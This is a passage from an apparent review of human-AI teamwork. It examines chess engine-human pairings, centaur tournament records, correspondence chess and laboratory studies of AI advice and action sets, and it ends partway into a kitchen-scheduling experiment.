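| Value of the opponent's pieces, in points | 22.7 | 27.7 |
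| Opponent's legal moves | 26.7 | 32.5 |
| Opponent's attacking moves | 18.5 | 22.5 |

The two groups overlap heavily, so no single feature separates them well. The largest effect was 0.61, on a scale where 0.5 means no difference and 1 means complete separation. A weighted sum of the features also failed as a selector because it chose the same partner every time. But a deep neural network trained to copy the original selector using only these features brought the team's score to 0.47. The features therefore contain useful information, but only in combinations too complicated to turn into advice such as "trust the human in closed positions".

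### When the engine pulls ahead

Shoresh and Loewenstein repeated the experiment with three stronger versions of Leela, while Maia stayed the same. They also strengthened the opponent each time, so that Leela alone always scored close to 0.5.

The learned selector and the expert both outperformed Leela alone when the gap between the partners was smallest, and the expert did better than the selector. Neither outperformed Leela alone at the two larger gaps, although the oracle produced a substantial gain in all three teams.

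The oracle rarely chose the weaker partner, Maia. This suggests that Maia's contribution came from only a few important decisions, which would explain why the other selectors couldn't find them. A learned selector has few examples of such decisions to train on, and whenever it wrongly chooses Maia, it replaces a strong move with a weaker one. However, the oracle may have chosen Maia rarely partly because its design assumes that the stronger partner will play the rest of the game.

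### Why the oracle is not a usable method

Whenever the partners disagree, the oracle plays the game out after each proposed move, with the better partner making the team's remaining moves. It then chooses the proposal that led to the better result. The simulated opponent uses the same policy as the real one, so the oracle can test how this opponent will reply before the team commits to a move, which no player in a real game can do.

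This access can make luck look like skill. Suppose two moves are equally good, and each wins half the time because of later mistakes that nobody could foresee. A selector that can play out both games in advance loses only if both moves lose, so it wins 75% of the time if the results are independent. With three such choices in a game, it would win about 94% of the time. The team wins more often because it gets several attempts and keeps the best one, without any special insight from either partner.

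Results in real games are not independent in this way, but the same effect probably accounts for part of the 0.799. Two slightly different copies of Leela might also give an oracle a large gain. A test of such a pair would help show how much of the potential comes from Maia's human style of play, but Shoresh and Loewenstein don't report one.

The oracle is still useful as a measure of potential, because it shows that some sequence of choices between the two partners' moves would have won far more games. A full calculation of every possible sequence could find even better ones, since the approximate oracle follows only one continuation per move. But the oracle's score doesn't show that anyone could identify the right choices in time.

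### Leaving positions a weaker partner can handle

Selectors decide when to use the weaker partner, but they don't change how either partner plays. In 2024 simulations by Hamade and colleagues, the stronger partner can't choose when the weaker one acts, so it has to adapt its own moves to suit that partner instead.

They used the two formats described earlier: random alternation, where a coin toss decides who makes each move, and hand and brain, where the stronger partner names a type of piece and the weaker one chooses the move. The weaker partner was Maia 1100. The standard stronger partner was a version of Leela with an estimated rating of 3050, far above any human. Hamade and colleagues replaced Leela in one of the two teams with an agent designed to work with Maia:

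- The tree agent searches ahead using only Maia's predictions. It plans as if every later move, by either side, will be one that Maia might play.
- The expector has models of the other players. In random alternation, it considers Leela's top five moves and simulates the next two turns for every combination of who might play them. It then picks the move with the highest average chance of winning. In hand and brain, it picks the type of piece that gives the best average result, given how Maia is likely to move it.
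- The attuned agent is a copy of Leela with further training on 10,000 games between teams of Leela and Maia.

Each team then played at least 1,000 games against a team of Leela and Maia. A score above 50% means the new agent was a better partner for Maia than Leela was.

| Agent in Leela's place | Team score, random alternation | Team score, hand and brain | Score alone against Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
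| Tree | 56.5% | 60% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 56.5% | 14% |
| Attuned | 55% | 55% | 12.5% (alternation version), 4.5% (hand-and-brain version) |
| A second Maia | 7.5% | 27.5% | 0% |

All three agents were better partners than Leela, although Leela beat them easily in ordinary chess. The last row rules out the explanation that Maia simply needs a partner that plays like itself.

In random alternation, the expector made larger errors than Leela, but it reduced its partner's errors by more. The expector's moves lowered the team's chance of winning by an average of 1.37 percentage points, compared with 1.16 for Leela's. Maia's moves lowered it by an average of 3.37 points when Maia played alongside the expector, compared with 4.21 when it played alongside Leela.

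These results do not test complementarity, because Hamade and colleagues compared teams with other teams. Maia's moves lost about three times as much value as the strong partner's, so a team that lets Maia make half the moves would almost certainly lose to Leela alone. The hand-and-brain format provides some evidence of augmentation, since a team of Leela and Maia scored 60% against Maia alone.

### Helping a partner and tricking an opponent

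An agent can use its knowledge of Maia to leave its own Maia in positions where good moves are easy to find, or to put the opposing Maia in positions that it tends to misplay.

The opposing Maia's error was 1.38 points larger right after a move by the expector than after a move by the expector's own partner. Leela had no such effect. The expector's partner also made smaller errors on its next turn, especially when the opposing Leela had moved in between. The tree and attuned agents had weaker immediate effects, but they seemed to steer the game towards positions that suited their partner in the longer run.

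Hamade and colleagues then built two limited versions of the expector. The full version had scored 66.5%. The version designed only to trick the opponent scored 62.5%, and the one designed only to help its partner scored 57%. The 57% result is more relevant to most uses outside games, because a doctor working with software, for example, has no opponent to trick.

Tricking also explains much of the success in hand and brain. The tree agent scored highest in that format even though its choices of piece made its partner's moves slightly worse on average than if Maia had chosen freely. It gained by causing larger errors on the other side.

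Narrowing a partner's options can also reduce the team's chance of winning. When the choice of piece led Maia to play the move the stronger partner intended, the team's chance of winning was typically 4 to 6 percentage points higher than with Maia's original choice. But sometimes Maia had to give up its first choice and then played an unintended move with the named piece, which lowered the team's chance by 1 to 2 points on average.

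### Partners the agents were not designed for

In these tests, the agents had an accurate model of their partner, which a real system would lack. Hamade and colleagues therefore tested the expector with clones of 23 individual players, rated between 1400 and 1900. For each player, the expector used the general version of Maia closest to the player's rating. Its median score fell to 53.3%, but it still clearly beat Leela as a partner for 18 of the 23 players. For the other five, the result was still unclear after 3,000 games.

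For two other players, the researchers compared a general model with one built for each player. The expector scored 57% and 53% with the general model, and 68% and 66.5% with the individual models. Most of the benefit came from modeling the particular partner, not just players of similar strength.

Overestimating a partner was safer than underestimating one. All three agents designed for Maia 1900 were still better partners than Leela when they played with Maia 1100. But in hand and brain, the expector and the attuned agent designed for Maia 1100 scored only 45.5% and 37.5% with Maia 1900. Hamade and colleagues suggest that agents designed for weaker players take more risks to exploit mistakes, and these risks backfire when the mistakes don't happen.

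The partner's playing style also mattered. When a weakened Stockfish of about the same strength replaced Maia, the expector and the attuned agent both scored 44%, so Leela was now the better partner. An expector built for this version of Stockfish scored 55%. A model that matches a partner's skill but not its style can therefore be worse than no model.

### Tests with real players

In *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026), Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues tested with real people whether the best move depends on who has to play the moves that follow. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) reports that an engine's evaluation often depends on a precise sequence of moves that most players couldn't find.

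Narayanan and colleagues trained a clone on 256 million positions to predict both a player's moves and the result that a player of that rating can expect. If the AI may replace only one of the player's moves, the benefit of playing move a in position s is

Q(human, s, a) − V(human, s)

V is the player's expected result without help, and Q is their expected result if move a is played and they continue alone. The AI should choose the move with the highest Q, which may differ from Stockfish's choice.

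In simulations, the moves chosen this way did better than Stockfish's at every rating from 800 to 2400. The advantage was more than two percentage points for players rated 800 but only about 0.3 for players rated 2400, who are better at following up strong moves.

Whether the human-aware moves did better than Stockfish's also depended on the AI's share of the moves. For players rated 800, the human-aware moves did better when the AI made up to half the moves. For players rated 2400, they did better only when the AI made up to about 5% of the moves, and above that Stockfish's did better. The more often the AI steps in, the less the result depends on how the human would continue.

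The researchers then recruited 20 people from chess clubs, who played 600 games in total. Each game began just after one of three moves: the one a person had originally played, Stockfish's choice or the human-aware choice. The participant played on alone against the clone. Detecting an advantage of one or two points would have taken tens of thousands of games, so the researchers used only positions where the clone predicted that the human-aware move would gain at least 20 points over Stockfish's.

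For players rated below 2000, the human-aware moves did significantly better than both alternatives, and the differences exceeded 35 points at the lowest level. For the strongest players, the human-aware moves did no better than Stockfish's, although the clone had predicted the same minimum advantage for them. The clone apparently underestimated how well strong players can follow up an engine's move, which fits clones' difficulty in imitating experts.

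The experiment confirms that the effect exists in real people and that a clone can help find it. But the positions were too unusual to show how much an ordinary player would gain over a whole game, and the participants could not reject a move. The result is augmentation, since Stockfish alone could have played the games better.

In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals*, Nargund, Caetano and colleagues (2025) let real people act as the selector. In their version of hand and brain, 21 players teamed up with Maia 1500 and decided before each move whether to name the piece or choose the move. They played against a program rated close to their own level.

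The teams won 13 games, drew 4 and lost 4. Neither the players nor Maia played the same opponents alone, so there is no baseline for judging whether teamwork helped. Some players were also much weaker than Maia, so a good result may simply reflect Maia's strength.

Players changed roles on about a third of their turns. The average error on the moves that followed was about 29% larger than when they kept the same role, after adjusting for differences between players. Switching may not have caused the larger errors, since players may have switched when they were already unsure what to do.

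In interviews, players said they changed roles partly because of what they thought of their partner, though nobody had told them how strong it was. Some chose to name the piece so that the AI would have fewer ways to make a mistake, and one did this after losing a knight to a single bad move. Another became convinced that the AI was playing badly on purpose. Maia can imitate the moves people make on their own, but it was not trained on how they respond to a partner they distrust.

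## Competition records: human-computer teams in chess

People have entered chess tournaments with computer help since 1998, often for substantial prizes and sometimes against engines playing alone. Garry Kasparov, then world champion, introduced the first format, "advanced chess", in which each player consults an engine during the game but decides every move. He played the first such match in 1998, against Veselin Topalov, and it ended 3–3 according to *The Rise and Fall*, an online history of the format. More events for top players followed in León, Spain, until 2002. These events could not test complementarity, because both sides had computer help.

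In the freestyle tournaments of 2005 to 2008, entrants could use any software, any computers and any number of helpers, or let an engine play by itself. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored the best-known series, which consisted of eight online tournaments.

### The amateurs who won in 2005

Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire, won the first tournament under the name ZackS. Their ratings were 1685 and 1398, and they used three PCs and four engines, according to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005). In the final they beat Vladimir Dobrov, a grandmaster (the highest title in chess), by 2.5 to 1.5. Dobrov also had computers and help from a colleague rated above 2600. In ordinary chess, a player rated 1,000 points above Cramton and Stephen should score more than 99% against them.

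Powerful hardware did not decide the event either. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that two versions of Hydra, a program that ran on special chess hardware, failed to reach the quarter-finals. The 16-processor version played without human involvement and scored 3.5 out of 8, compared with 6.5 for ZackS. The 32-processor version had a human who could intervene and scored 4, though its team had installed it only two days earlier and had not fully tested it.

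Kasparov argued in 2017 that the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions made up for the grandmasters' better understanding of chess (quoted in Krakowski, Luger and Raisch, 2023, *Artificial Intelligence and the Changing Sources of Competitive Advantage*).

The winners' account, in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), partly supports this. They usually started with up to three candidate moves, from their own experience or from agreement among the engines. Each then analysed different lines, and when one found something strong, they compared the engines' evaluations of it together. Sometimes they overruled the engines. In the third game of the final, which put them ahead, almost every engine preferred a small pawn move, but the winners moved their queen to make it harder for Dobrov to advance in the centre.

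Their win in that game resulted from extensive preparation as well as good use of engines during play. Stephen had tested the opening in hundreds of engine games, and their preparation covered the first 17 moves. Because each move added 15 seconds to the clock, they had two minutes more at move 16 than at the start, and they later used the extra time to study the position.

The other three semi-finalists in 2005 were grandmasters, so chess skill was probably still useful. ZackS also didn't stay at the top. In *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007), Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who reported on the series, published a freestyle rating list that placed ZackS 33rd of the 118 entrants with at least 15 rated games. Rivals may have caught up, or the team may have been lucky in 2005.

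### Did centaurs win every event?

People were clearly part of the winning entry in at least five of the eight tournaments, but the second, in April 2006, is doubtful. Nickel (2006), in *Zor-Champ wins Freestyle Tournament*, reported that the winner was Zor_champ, a team that used Hydra. Hydra had played under the Zor_champ name in 2005 without human involvement. In later reports, Nickel described Zorchamp as a person, so someone may have been directing the program in 2006, but it is unclear whether anyone chose or overruled its moves.

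Vasik Rajlich, who wrote the engine Rybka, came second playing with its help. Rybka playing alone came third. Games were fast, with 45 minutes per player plus 5 seconds per move, and four of the eight finalists were engines playing alone. The organisers then lengthened the games so that people could contribute more. The later results of human-computer teams therefore depend partly on rules designed to help them.

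In the sixth tournament, in 2007, an engine called Mission Control came first among 112 entrants in the qualifying stage. It was a copy of Rybka that ran on 32 processors without human help. It came sixth in the ten-player final, where centaurs took the top four places. However, the fourth-placed team had used human help in only two of its nine games, so a result credited to a centaur can be mostly the engine's work.

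Nickel (2014) notes in *The Freestyle Battle 2014* that centaurs had a bigger advantage in round-robin events than in open tournaments, where they had little time to prepare for each opponent. Mission Control's two results fit this pattern. In the first round of the final, a centaur team steered it into a sharp opening, then played a fairly new move that its stored openings didn't cover. Mission Control kept playing quickly. Three moves later, the centaur played a bishop move that depended on a sacrifice six moves further on. This was deeper than Mission Control could search in the time it had, and by the time its search reached the sacrifice, its position was lost.

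The centaurs' advantage is less clear in move quality. Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013) used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate 850 performances from the eight freestyle tournaments and 849 from computer-only events. Freestyle entries had 85 of the 100 highest rates of agreement with the moves Stockfish rated best. But when Regan ranked performances by average error, freestyle entries took slightly less than half of the top places. Average error is probably the better measure, because a move can differ from Stockfish's choice and be just as good. The freestyle group included engines playing alone, and some of the computer-only games allowed more time for each move.

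### Centaurs against engines in 2014

The Freestyle Battle of 2014 provides the best direct comparison. Thirty invited players each played all the others once, with 90 minutes per player plus 15 seconds per move. Before each round, each player could either play as a centaur or let an engine play automatically. Sixteen always played as centaurs, two always used an engine, and the other twelve did both.

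After 18 of the 29 rounds, centaurs had played 96 games against engines. They had won 24, drawn 59 and lost 13, for a score of 53.5 to 42.5, or 55.7%. If s is a side's share of the points, the corresponding rating gap is

gap = 400 × log₁₀(s / (1 − s))

The centaurs' lead therefore corresponds to about 40 rating points. If we treat the games as independent, the standard error of their score is about 3.1 percentage points, so the score was about 1.8 standard errors above 50%. Two equally strong sides would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 7% of the time.

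The centaurs also had White more often, and White moves first, which is an advantage:

| Centaurs' colour | Games | Wins | Draws | Losses | Centaurs' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 54 | 20 | 30 | 4 | 64.8% |
| Black | 42 | 4 | 29 | 9 | 44.0% |

If we give both colours equal weight, the centaurs' score falls to 54.4%. The rating gap is then about 31 points, and the lead is only 1.5 standard errors. Nickel concludes that the centaurs benefited mainly from exploiting an advantage in the opening, and that their superiority nearly disappeared without one.

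The result also depended on which engine they faced:

| Engine | Games | Centaur wins | Draws | Centaur losses | Centaurs' score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 48 | 14 | 26 | 8 | 56% |
| Cryptic | 30 | 4 | 22 | 4 | 50% |
| Houdini 4 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 69% |
| Komodo | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 50% |

Cryptic was a private engine that two entrants from Abu Dhabi ran on machines with 16 or more processor cores. Most entrants had computers with four or six cores, though they usually ran two of them at once. The centaurs only broke even against Cryptic, so better hardware may have been enough to cancel their advantage, although 30 games are too few to be sure. A better-controlled test of complementarity would give both sides the same engines and computers.

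Nine players who normally competed as centaurs sometimes let an engine play alone when they had other commitments. In some of the engines' 96 games, the engine was therefore filling in for an absent human, possibly with less preparation for that opponent.

Anson Williams of England and a team of helpers won the Freestyle Battle 2014 with 20.5 points from 29 games, one point ahead of Alvin Alcala of the Philippines, according to The Week in Chess' *Intagrand wins the Freestyle Battle 2014* (2014). Williams had already won a freestyle tournament in 2007, and Alcala had won freestyle cups on another server in 2011 and 2013. Their repeated success suggests a lasting advantage, which could have come from skill, preparation, equipment or good helpers.

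### What the humans did

Nickel describes the human partners in centaur teams deciding how much time to spend on each move, comparing engines that disagreed, choosing between moves that the engines rated equally, and selecting which lines to analyse more deeply. They also applied general knowledge of chess structures and looked for weaknesses in the opponent's engine. They rarely tried to out-calculate their own engine.

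Much of this work took place before the game. Alcala built a large database of games and tested openings by running engines against each other, according to *Portrait of Alvin Alcala*. In the fifth round of the 2014 event, another player beat an automatic engine that played the French Defence opening. Automatic engines are predictable, so Alcala prepared for the same opening before playing that engine.

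One game from 2014 shows how choosing a line to analyse can help. Erdogan Günes spent three and a half minutes on a move and then exchanged queens, which led to an even endgame. A queen check would have won, but only with a rook sacrifice that takes about ten moves to work. Günes trusted the engines, which rated the check as roughly equal.

In tests after the game, Stockfish took three minutes on an ordinary PC to find that the check was winning, and Houdini took 80 minutes even to prefer it to other moves. But when someone entered the check and the next three obvious moves by hand, Stockfish found the rook sacrifice in about half a minute. A person who suspected that the check was strong could therefore have sped up the search without seeing the sacrifice.

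Human involvement also had disadvantages. Centaurs entered their moves by hand, which took time and led to mistakes. An automatic engine could play its opening moves instantly and build up extra time, then analyse without interruption while its opponent was thinking. Helpers could share the analysis, but coordinating them took time. ZackS had a similar problem in 2005, when the two partners argued over a promising position and then chose a move that lost most of their advantage.

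The balance between these benefits and drawbacks depends on the time available. With more time, a person can explore more lines and compare more engines. But the engine also searches more deeply, so it is less likely to miss something that a person could point out.

### Who makes a good partner for an engine?

Krakowski and colleagues examined whether good chess players also play well as centaurs. They identified 112 members of the international chess federation who had played in centaur or engine tournaments by 2017, then collected these players' conventional tournament games from 2000 onward. They compared the same people in 4,929 conventional games, 905 centaur games and 122 engine games. In the engine games, the program played alone after a person had chosen it, adjusted its settings and prepared its openings.

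The study measured centaur skill by each player's earlier results in centaur tournaments, and measured skill in engine games in the same way. The table gives the estimated effect, in percentage points, of one standard deviation more of each skill. One standard deviation in chess rating is 183 points.

| Skill | Type of game | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess rating | Conventional | +22 | −16 |
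| Ordinary chess rating | Centaur | No clear effect | About −2 |
| Centaur skill | Centaur | +7.6 | No clear effect |
| Skill in engine games | Engine | No clear effect | −8.4 |

A higher chess rating barely helped a centaur win, though it may have prevented a few losses. Ordinary chess skill also did not predict centaur skill. In engine games, there was weak evidence of a slightly negative relationship.

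Krakowski and colleagues had information on the backgrounds of 12 of the 20 tournament winners in their sample. Ten had studied computer science, data science or software engineering. Only six had an official chess rating, with an average of 1,994, well below grandmaster level. These figures support Kasparov's view of the 2005 result better than that single tournament does.

One alternative explanation is that the best chess players avoided centaur chess. There was little sign of this in 2005, when the players' average rating was 2,462 in centaur games and 2,487 in conventional ones. By 2014, the centaur average had fallen to 1,928. Krakowski and colleagues think strong players left because their chess skill had lost its value there. When they looked only at 2005 to 2008, before most of this decline, they still found that chess skill made little difference.

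Equipment is harder to rule out. The researchers found no effect of the engine's rating, but strong engines were free or cheap, so most players could use one. They did not control for computing power, so a player who did well in one tournament after another because of a much faster computer would appear to have centaur skill. The measure could also reflect the quality of a player's opening database. As a check, they replaced past results as the measure of skill with the number of different engines a player had used, and found that players who had used more engines lost fewer centaur games.

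The result for engine games is less secure because the sample is small. When the researchers added the engine's rating to the analysis, only 74 games had the necessary data, and the effect of skill was no longer statistically significant. They attribute this to the smaller sample, because the effect was also not significant in the same 74 games when they left the rating out.

Draws were also more common with computer help, making up 39% of conventional games, 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games. The gap between centaur and engine games may be due to their dates, because all the engine tournaments in the sample took place from 2014 to 2016, when engines were much stronger than in the first centaur tournaments. The gap is therefore not clear evidence that the people in centaur games were still creating winning chances that engines alone did not.

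The study compares centaurs with other centaurs, so it can't test whether the combination outperforms either partner alone. It shows that some entrants consistently got more from the combination than others did, but this could be true even if all of them would have done better by letting the engine play alone.

### Correspondence chess today

Top-level correspondence chess is now the main place to look for a human contribution. Players can use engines freely and spend days or weeks on a move, so the slowness that hurt human-computer teams in freestyle chess hardly matters.

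Almost all the games are draws. Jon Edwards of the United States won the 32nd World Championship final, which ended in 2022, with two wins and 14 draws. According to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022), one win followed a blunder that was probably an error in entering a move, and the other was against a player who seems to have forfeited nearly all of their games. Apart from that blunder and the forfeits, only one of 120 games had a winner. Edwards said he spent thousands of hours trying unsuccessfully to win another game.

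The next final ended in August 2025 with 126 draws and 10 wins. All ten wins resulted from the death of one player, the former champion A. S. Dronov, and the ten opponents who received them now share the title (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The 34th final began in December 2024, and by August 2026, 54% of its games had finished, all as draws (Tani, 2026, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*).

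The clearest human effects on recent finals were a probable entry error, forfeits and a death. The one ordinary win might have come partly from human insight, but the result alone can't show whether the player or an engine found the winning idea.

The players may still contribute something. If both sides avoid serious mistakes, the game will usually be a draw however much the human adds to the analysis. A team and an engine that can both hold a draw against any opponent in the tournament will get the same score, even if one analyzes the positions better. These championships also don't include engines playing alone, so they give no estimate of V(AI).

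A human contribution would now be hard to detect even in a direct match. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments are draws. If centaurs played engines with that draw rate and won the remaining games in the same proportion as in 2014 (24 wins for every 13 losses), their advantage would shrink from 40 rating points to about 2. They would then need roughly 2,300 games to get a lead of two standard errors, compared with the 136 games in a 17-player championship final.

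By 2018, some people already saw the decline of the centaur in chess as a sign of what would happen in other work. *Gwern about centaurs* (avturchin, 2018) reposted one such prediction. The draw rate in chess is weak evidence for it, because most jobs have no equivalent of a draw, a result that a good decision-maker and a slightly better one will both reach nearly every time.

Organisers are trying to make smaller advantages count. In November 2025, thirteen strong correspondence players began a 78-game tournament to test a scoring system by Venceslav Rutar. A win scores 5–0, but a draw can score 3–1 if one side finishes with more material. Another test event starts games from unbalanced openings, as engine championships do, according to a forum discussion, *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025). Both changes could reveal differences between players that don't show up in ordinary scores, but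 to measure what the humans add, the organisers would also have to let engines enter alone.

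## Laboratory experiments: AI that advises people or narrows their choices

Unlike the chess championships, laboratory experiments can provide a score for the AI alone on the same task. In their 2024 review, Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. Many tested several kinds of team, so the experiments yielded 370 results.

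The experiments used different scoring systems, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g. This is the difference between two average scores, measured in standard deviations of individual scores.

| Comparison | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Team against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Team against the better partner | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Team against the better partner, where that was the human | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
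| Team against the better partner, where that was the AI | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The average team therefore showed augmentation but not complementarity. When the human was stronger than the AI, however, teams outperformed both partners on average. Results varied widely, and chance explains only about 2% of the variation in the second row, so the average is a poor predictor of any particular team's performance.

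Vaccaro and colleagues did not record how many of the tasks were sequential. About 85% of the results came from tasks with a fixed list of options, such as deciding whether a hotel review is genuine. In more than 95% of the systems, the AI gave input and the human made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned the human and the AI separate parts of the task in advance. Their average g was 0.22, but the confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be anything from a moderate loss to a large gain. Although the review is good evidence about advice on single decisions, it is weak evidence about shared control of a series of decisions.

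A newer analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), covers only generative AI, such as chatbots. By October 26, 2026, AI agents had searched for papers, read them and extracted 1,955 results from 420 of them. Teams again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) and worse than the better partner (g = −0.35). The confidence interval for the second figure (−0.52 to −0.18) overlaps with the 2024 one, so there is no clear sign that generative AI has made complementarity easier or harder to achieve.

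Only 171 of the 1,955 results, about 9%, included a score for the AI alone. Teams did better in experiments where the partners handled different parts of the task, but those experiments may have differed in other ways. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, so some errors in the data probably remain.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

People who have the final say can make two opposite mistakes. Over-reliance means accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. Suppose an AI and a human each judge the same 100 unrelated cases:

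| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human right | 48 | 12 |
| Human wrong | 32 | 8 |

The AI alone gets 80 right and the human alone gets 60. If the human sees the AI's answers and makes the final choice, the team can gain up to 12 cases by rejecting bad advice and lose up to 32 by rejecting good advice. A human who sticks to their own answer in half of all disagreements, whoever is right, gains 6 and loses 16, so the team gets 70 right. For the team to beat the AI, a human who corrects 6 of its errors has to reject good advice in fewer than 6 of the 32 cases.

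The same arithmetic applies when the human and the AI switch places, so it doesn't explain why teams do better when the human is the stronger partner. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. Having the final say may also matter, because a person who ignores the AI matches the stronger partner's score only if that person is the stronger partner.

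*More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a paper on advice from several AIs at once, warns that language models' confident and persuasive style may encourage over-reliance. Several AIs that agree could also pressure a person to conform, even if they all rely on the same evidence.

Feedback might help people learn when to trust an AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* found tentative signs of better teamwork in experiments where people learned how their decisions had turned out. Teams tended to outperform both partners when people got feedback and the AI explained its advice, but tended to do worse than the better partner when the AI gave explanations without feedback. This comparison is between different experiments, so feedback may not be the cause.

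Feedback is harder to learn from in a series of decisions, because a bad final score doesn't show which decision or whose advice was at fault. *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) studies this problem with a game in which AI advisers make recommendations at every decision. After each of six games, participants described the situations in which they thought each adviser had been wrong.

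It can also be unclear which rejections of advice are mistakes. A driver who refuses the fastest road is not under-relying on the app if they would take a wrong turn at the next junction on that road.

### The wildfire game

With an action set, people have to choose from the AI's short list, so they never have to decide whether to trust its advice. Straitouri and colleagues tested this with 1,600 people recruited online, who each played ten games fighting a forest fire. To encourage effort, the researchers doubled the pay of the top 10% of players.

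The forest is a grid of 100 tiles, which can be healthy, burning or burnt. At each step the player waters one burning tile, which puts the fire out and leaves the tile burnt. Other burning tiles go out by themselves after three steps. Fire spreads more easily to tiles with more trees. If a healthy tile has n burning neighbours, and each would set it alight with probability p, it catches fire with probability

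1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A tile with three trees has p = 0.3, so two burning neighbours give it a 51% chance of catching fire. The game ends when nothing is burning, and the score is the number of healthy tiles left, so a good player has to think ahead. Watering a fire that is about to go out wastes a turn, while stopping one at the edge of a dense patch can save many tiles later.

The AI was a neural network that had learned the game from 150,000 practice games without a human partner. It gives every burning tile a score for how well the game should go if the player waters that tile next. The software rescales the scores so that the best tile gets 1 and the worst gets 0, then applies the margin ε and the random boost described earlier. The boost is usually less than 0.02. In this invented example, the player's options depend on ε as follows:

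| Tile | AI's score | Available if ε = 0.10? | Available if ε = 0.14? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | Always | Always |
| B | 0.95 | Always | Always |
| C | 0.85 | Almost never | 32% of the time |
| D | 0.00 | Never | Never |

Tile C is 0.15 below the top score. If ε is 0.14, the tile needs a random boost of at least 0.01 to become available, which happens about a third of the time. The random boost makes the tile's chance of being available rise gradually with ε instead of jumping when ε reaches 0.15, so a small change in ε can cause only a limited change in the average result.

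This smoothness makes it possible to search for the best ε without trying every value. The search works as follows:

1. Split the range from 0 to 1 into two intervals.
2. Have people play a number of games with ε set to the midpoint of each interval.
3. Drop any interval whose average result is too far below the best one.
4. Cut the remaining intervals in half and repeat, with more games per interval and a stricter cut-off each time, until the budget of games runs out.

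Straitouri and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the chosen setting gets closer to the best one as the budget grows. The cut-off depends on how fast the average result can change with ε. Their proof puts the limit on this rate at over a million points per unit of ε in this game, where scores run from 0 to 100. They used 150 instead, so the search's success in practice doesn't depend on the proven limit.

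The researchers also simulated the search instead of running it live, using recorded results from 400 games that people had played at each of about 40 settings. The search found the best setting with fewer games than a method that divided its games equally among 100 settings. But the run they illustrate had a budget of 30,000 games, nearly twice as many as people had played. A hospital or fire service would struggle to collect that much experience to tune one number.

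### How much the people added

At the best setting, people who chose from action sets did 29.65% better than people who played without help, and 2.31% better than the AI alone. Results were best when ε was around 0.1, which let players choose only among tiles that the AI scored almost equally.

The reward in this game is minus the number of tiles that catch fire, so the percentages describe how much less forest burned. If we set the average loss for people alone at 100, the results are:

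| Who chooses | Average loss |
|---|---|
| People alone | 100 |
| AI alone | 72.0 |
| People with action sets, best setting | 70.4 |

The AI playing alone would have achieved about 94% of the team's improvement over unaided people. The other 6% is the evidence that the team outperforms either partner. In a game where the AI alone would lose 40 tiles, the team would lose about 39.

Such a small advantage could be partly luck, because the researchers chose the best setting and measured its advantage on the same games. With 40 settings, the one with the highest average is likely to have had some good luck. Some settings also leave the player almost no choice, so the team plays nearly as the AI would alone, and the true best setting can't be much worse than that. The setting with the highest measured average would therefore probably look better than the AI even if people added nothing.

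Straitouri and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the team's results for ε between 0.08 and 0.12 and the AI's (p = 0.01). A rough correction for the choice of settings weakens this evidence. The densely tested range from 0 to 0.3 contains about six groups of this width, so if none were truly better than the AI, the chance that at least one would pass such a test is at most 6%. However, several settings did better than the AI, which makes luck a less likely explanation. A new set of games at the chosen setting would settle whether the team outperforms the AI.

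Even if the advantage is real, it may not have required human judgement. Straitouri and colleagues don't report how well a program would do if it picked tiles at random from the same action sets. If the AI's scores are unreliable among its top few tiles, choosing at random might reduce performance very little. A program that followed a simple rule, such as watering the fire next to the densest forest, might even do as well as people did. The researchers had already built simulated players with rules like this to plan the experiment, so they could run both comparisons without recruiting anyone.

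The AI received the full state of the game, so people had no private information to contribute. Anything they added probably came from correcting errors in the AI's scores. A better AI would make smaller errors, and one that lost only 2.31% less forest would match this team. Better scores would also improve the action sets, so a team using the better AI might still outperform it, but no team could outperform an AI that played optimally. The AI in this experiment was a small network, and a program that simulated many possible fires before each choice might already do better.

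Action sets may be more useful when the person knows something the AI doesn't. The system's designers had such cases in mind, but the wildfire game doesn't test them. An action set could also do harm in these cases, because the AI might exclude the option that the person's information would favour. Straitouri and colleagues suggest letting ε vary with the situation, which could give people more freedom where the AI is likely to lack relevant information.

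### One tip for a whole task

An AI can also help without being involved in each decision. Bastani, Bastani and Sinchaisri (2025), in *Improving Human Sequential Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*, gave people a single sentence of advice about running a virtual kitchen. The player assigns jobs to a chef, a sous-chef and a server, who together have to make four burgers as quickly as possible. Each burger needs chopping, cooking and plating, in that order, and the workers take different numbers of steps:

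| Worker | Chopping | Cooking | Plating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chef | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| Sous-chef | 2 | 8 | 2 |
| Server | 3 | 12 | 1 |

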